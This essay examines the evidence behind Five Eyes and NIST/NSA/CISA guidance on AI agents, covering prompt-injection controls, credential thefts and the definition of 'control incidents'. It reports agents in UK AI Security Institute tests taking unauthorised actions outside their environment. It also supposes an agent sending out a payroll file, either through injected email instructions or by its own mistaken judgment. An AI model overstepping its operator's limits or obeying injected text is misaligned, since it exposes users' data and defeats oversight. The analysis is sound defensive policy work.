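The Five Eyes guidance cites no trial in which agents with its controls resisted attacks better than agents without them. It lists using test results to validate new security practices as work still to be done. The evidence therefore comes from tests of individual controls, whose results differ widely. Checks outside the model stopped every static attack on FIDES and CaMeL, although they also prevented much legitimate work. The filters that Nasr and colleagues tested mostly failed against attackers who adapted. The agencies recommend both kinds of control without saying that one has a much better record.

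Security audits such as NVIDIA's provide some further support, but NVIDIA's testers didn't compare otherwise identical agents with and without each control.

Two credential thefts show that at least part of the advice addresses a real danger. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations, according to Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*. In October 2026, the coding-agent service OpenCode told some users that their access keys for other AI providers had leaked. Lebanon24 reports that 1.4% of users were affected and that some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night.

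Anyone holding these tokens and keys could use them without deceiving a model with text. Tokens with narrower permissions would have exposed less of the Drift customers' data, and an agent that never holds a key can't leak it. The two cases are therefore good evidence for the advice on credentials, but little evidence for or against the advice on injection. They don't show whether organisations that followed either set of advice did better than those that didn't.

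Surveys of compliance are even weaker evidence. Kovalsky writes that the guidance's core instruction is to inventory everything an agency's agents can reach, and that few US agencies can do this. He works for Netskope, a security company with an interest in selling to those agencies. One of his sources is a May 2026 survey of 275 people in the federal government. The guidance came out that same month, so agencies had barely had time to respond, and the survey is at best a baseline for measuring compliance.

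Help Net Security cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that 80% of organisations have adopted AI but only 10% have AI governance. The estimate covers all uses of AI, so it can't show how many agents have suitable permissions. An organisation may also restrict an agent sensibly without calling it AI governance. The same article cites 2025 IBM research that found breaches cost organisations with a lot of unapproved AI use $670,000 more on average. Those organisations may have been careless in other ways too, so the whole difference can't be attributed to AI.

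An organisation that follows the strictest version of the guidance is probably safe enough, largely because its agents can't access anything valuable. For an assistant like Maria's, the controls should greatly reduce what a stranger can steal or damage. They don't guarantee that the agent will use its remaining access as she intended, and nobody has measured how often it would fail to do so.

### Why the October incident practices leave out injection

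Organisations need to respond when a hijacking gets past these controls, but the latest US advice on incidents involving agents is not mainly about hijacking. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. (The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency.) The practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

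The central term is a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, as stated in a footnote. It isn't a control incident if Maria's agent sends out the payroll file because a stranger told it to by email, but it may be one if the agent wrongly decided this would help with her task.

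The agencies' reason is that in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary cyber security incident a system or its information is the target. NIST already has guidance on responding to ordinary cyber security incidents. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA also said that the practices were meant particularly for "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards".

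Recent tests show why such agents need attention. The UK AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised actions outside the test environment in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. They found no resulting harm. Another laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, Lebanon24 reports. The first rate is almost 2,000 times the second, presumably because the tests and the definitions of an incident differed. The Eurasia Review article argues that the agencies' distinction is justified because different causes may require different investigations.

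Critics reply that the distinction leaves out the people most likely to be harmed. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices neglect prompt injection and the identities that agents use. BeyondTrust's expert disagrees about identity, which he considers the strongest part of the document, but finds the exclusion of prompt injection hard to apply. Investigators start with an agent's identity, its permissions and a record of what it did, but they seldom know at first why it acted.

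The objection has some merit, but it matters less in the first hours of an incident. Whether Maria's agent was hijacked or made its own mistake, her company should stop the agent, revoke its credentials and preserve the logs. Several of the preparations, such as minimal access and a strict list of permitted connections, also limit harm in both cases. NIST may fill the gap, since MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering separate parts of its main incident-response guide for attacks on AI systems and for unintended actions.

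The exclusion matters more for reporting. The agencies ask organisations to share information about control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, even when no law requires it, but the request doesn't cover a successful injection because that doesn't count as a control incident. A company may still have to report the theft of its payroll file as an ordinary breach, but it needn't say that the attacker got in through the agent. The government could therefore receive the report without learning how often agents are hijacked.
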